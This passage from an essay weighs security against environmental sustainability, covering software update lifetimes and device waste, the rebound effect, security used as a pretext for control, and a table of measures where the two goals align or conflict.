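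Figures about AI have the same weakness. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, says that "green AI" initiatives lack independent verification and focus narrowly on carbon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the lack of precise estimates of general-purpose AI's energy use among the main gaps in the evidence. These gaps would make cheating hard to detect, though they don't prove that anyone is cheating.

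### Devices that outlast their updates

A connected device needs software updates to stay secure, but manufacturers often stop providing them while the hardware still works. If owners then throw the device away and replace it, making the new one uses energy and materials. According to the durability argument, longer security support would therefore reduce waste.

Anderson (2018), in *Making Security Sustainable*, contrasts phones, which might get security updates for two or three years, with cars, which will need them for twenty years or more. Cars in the UK were about 14 years old on average when scrapped. He uses the Jeep Cherokee to show why carmakers can't ignore flaws. In 2015, two researchers ran one off the road by remote control, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

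Anderson says that making a car causes about as much carbon as the fuel it burns over its lifetime, though he gives no source for this. If $M$ is the emissions from manufacturing, $F$ the emissions from 14 years of fuel and $L$ the car's life in years, the yearly emissions are

$$\frac{M}{L} + \frac{F}{14}$$

With $M = F$, scrapping the car after seven years instead of 14 raises them by 50%. If manufacturing causes only a quarter as much as the fuel, the increase is still 20%.

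Updating old software is difficult because the tools that built it may not run on modern computers. Newer tools can also introduce flaws. For example, a program may erase a secret key from memory after using it, but a newer compiler, which translates the program for the processor, may delete the erasing instruction because it doesn't affect the program's output. Anderson also asks who will pay for updates. Carmakers thought their responsibility for them ended five years after they sold the last car of a model, but many second-hand cars run in Africa for much longer.

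The link between lost updates and waste is the weakest part of the argument. *SoK* (Keleher, Barrera and Chiasson, 2026) notes that there is little data on how often people discard devices for security reasons. Earlier work it cites suggests that a security flaw alone may not make people discard a device. Owners may also replace it because it is slow or lacks new features.

Many people keep using old devices, whether or not they know the risk. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021) collected 294 flaws in discontinued products from D-Link, a maker of network equipment, and 182 of the flaws were discovered after support ended. The study also found more than 500,000 active devices with high-risk flaws. Keeping these devices in use avoids early waste, but attackers can take them over and use them to flood other systems with traffic. Longer support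 would keep some devices from being thrown away and make others safer to keep.

Keleher and colleagues give examples in which a company's security decisions put more direct pressure on owners to replace their devices. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and Windows 11 officially requires a security chip that millions of older PCs lack. In March 2025, Google let a security certificate expire for an old model of Chromecast, a device for playing video on a television, and the devices stopped working. Google later released an update that restored them, so the only ones wasted were those that owners had already thrown away.

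*Quantifying Device Usefulness* (2023) argues that people shouldn't use an obsolete device for banking but can still use it for games or as a calculator. It proposes that manufacturers let functions decline gradually instead of ending support abruptly.

The environmental benefit of extending a device's life also depends on the device. *Efficiency Is Not Enough*, a critique of efficiency as the main route to sustainable AI, puts manufacturing at about 10% of total emissions in data centres and 40 to 80% for phones, sensors and similar devices. In a made-up example, producing a new phone causes 60 kilograms of emissions and using it saves 0.8 kilograms a year compared with the old one. The new phone would take 75 years to offset the emissions from its production, so keeping the old one longer helps the climate. If producing a new server causes 1,500 kilograms but using it saves 800 kilograms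 a year, it offsets those emissions in less than two years, and keeping the old server for a long time may harm the climate.

Mühlberg points out that "sustainable" can mean that a system's security lasts or that the system does little harm to people and the planet. *Sustainable Security & Safety* uses the word in the first sense when it describes the mismatch between how long people expect systems to last and how long they stay secure. Anderson mainly does too, and gives the environment as one reason to care about how long security lasts. Lasting security reduces emissions only if people keep their devices for longer as a result and the old devices aren't too wasteful to run.

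### Objections

#### The totals may be small

The estimates for sponge sentences and reasoning puzzles suggest that only an enormous attack could raise the world's data-centre electricity use by 1%. This is a strong objection to treating deliberate emissions as a major climate threat, but it does little to weaken the other arguments. Draining a battery can disable a device while using almost no electricity, and false reporting can misstate all of a company's emissions, whatever their source.

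#### Most waste has no adversary

A coal-powered data centre causes the same emissions whether the questions it answers are sincere or hostile. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that the environmental harm from ordinary AI applications, including unintended harm, gets too little attention in the debate. Limits on hostile inputs would prevent almost none of this harm.

McDaniel's argument is the best reply, because its adversary doesn't have to be the one who wastes the energy. A company can cause waste through ordinary business and then misreport it. But accurate reporting only makes the waste visible, so a coal-powered data centre whose operator reports honestly meets all seven of his requirements for data and still pollutes.

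Another reply gives "security" a broader meaning. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that environmental damage from AI counts as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act because advanced models use a disproportionate amount of resources. It notes that the safety and security chapter of the Act's accompanying code lists environmental consequences among the risks to consider. The paper also proposes its own test for systemic risk, which the damage meets because it is widespread, interconnected and irreversible. Neither argument requires an attacker, so in Mühlberg's terms both concern safety. He similarly proposes that environmental sustainability should be a basic safety requirement for any system.

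Experts disagree about how serious the ordinary harm is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, one of whom wrote that all groups should count as highly vulnerable to this harm. Another comment described it as minor or moderate except where governance is weak.

#### Efficiency can raise total use

When an activity becomes cheaper, people often do more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total use goes up. It can be expressed as

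$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}}$$

Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day at 1 watt-hour each, or 1 gigawatt-hour in total. A new method halves the energy per request, so the expected saving is 0.5 gigawatt-hours. If the lower price attracts 50% more requests, the service uses 0.75 gigawatt-hours, so the actual saving is 0.25 gigawatt-hours and the rebound is 50%. If requests triple, the service uses 1.5 gigawatt-hours, more than before, and the rebound is 200%.

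*Efficiency Is Not Enough* gives the example of a researcher who finds a way to train a model faster and uses the time saved to run more experiments, which can take more energy than the original plan. It also says that several large companies have documented this rebound effect in their machine learning. Growth in demand alone is not evidence of a rebound, since demand might have grown without the improvement.

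The same problem applies to defences. A token limit that frees a tenth of a server's capacity may only let the operator sell that capacity to someone else. Users would get more useful work from the electricity, but total emissions wouldn't fall.

The rebound effect doesn't weaken the availability argument, which is about keeping a service working rather than lowering total use. A fixed limit on total emissions or a tax can counteract the rebound. Both depend on accurate figures, so the rebound effect strengthens the case for trustworthy data.

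#### Security may favour control over reduction

Keleher and colleagues say that companies can use security to justify neglecting sustainability. One example is the lock that stops anyone from installing unauthorised system software on an Android phone. It protects the owner against thieves, but after the manufacturer ends support, it can also stop the owner from installing software that would keep the phone useful. *Expert Assessment* warns that presenting AI as vital to national security can also help justify unsustainable practices.

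Monitoring energy use can create a security risk because, according to Hussain and colleagues, detailed records could reveal a user's location, behaviour or data, and perhaps help an attacker extract cryptographic keys. They propose methods for calculating on encrypted data, but these need substantial computing power.

Mühlberg argues that security engineers usually start by listing what to protect and then work out the threats to each item, without asking whether it needs to exist. In a data centre full of advertising profiles, this approach leads to stronger security measures and more machines to run them. He would first ask whether the company needs the profiles, because deleting them might let it switch off part of the data centre.

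The best reply is that control can be aimed at polluters instead of users. McDaniel's requirements include privacy, fairness and no reliance on a single authority. His research challenges cover privacy in detail but hardly explain how to achieve fairness. The security framing may also help get green measures approved, as long as the security benefit is real. Anne Currie, co-author of a white paper on green cloud software, told The Daily Swig in *Clean, green coding machine* that it is harder to make sustainability a priority in organisations than security.

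### Where the two goals agree and conflict

Keleher and colleagues compared 12 themes from research on sustainable design with 22 principles of computer security. They found far more agreement than conflict, with only four principles in limited tension with sustainability. They relied on their own judgement to make the comparison, and excluded papers mainly about energy efficiency, carbon emissions or AI. Their result is therefore good evidence about repairable, long-lasting products, but provides little evidence about language models or data centres.

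The table draws on their analysis and on the white paper.

| Measure | Effect on security | Effect on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Delete unneeded data | Leaves less to steal | Saves storage |
| Shut down abandoned programs | Removes unpatched software | Saves electricity |
| Provide updates for longer | Fixes flaws in old devices | Can delay replacement |
| Make parts easy to replace | Helps replace faulty parts, but may let in malicious ones | Extends the product's life |
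| Keep detailed activity logs | Helps investigate attacks | Uses more storage and computing |
| Make attackers do more computation | Deters attacks | Uses more energy |
| Destroy old disks | Removes data most reliably | Wastes usable hardware |

Changing a program's language can improve both sustainability and security, though not in every case. The white paper estimates that moving a program from Python to Rust could cut its processor use tenfold. The Daily Swig adds that Rust protects against memory errors, a common source of security flaws. Python already prevents most of these errors, however, so security improves more when developers replace C or C++ with Rust. C and C++ make memory errors easy, but they are already efficient, so the energy saving may be small.

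Some conflicts between security and sustainability depend on how often a security measure runs. A calculation that slows password guessing adds little energy use if each user logs in once a day, whereas a detector that checks every request uses energy all the time. Keleher and colleagues recommend considering this frequency and justifying wasteful security measures.

Sustainability and security are harder to reconcile when a company disposes of its old computers. Selling them lets someone else use them, but may also give the buyer customers' records. Keleher and colleagues favour systems that remove sensitive data automatically, which would make reuse safer, but an owner who can't confirm that the data is gone may still destroy a working disk.
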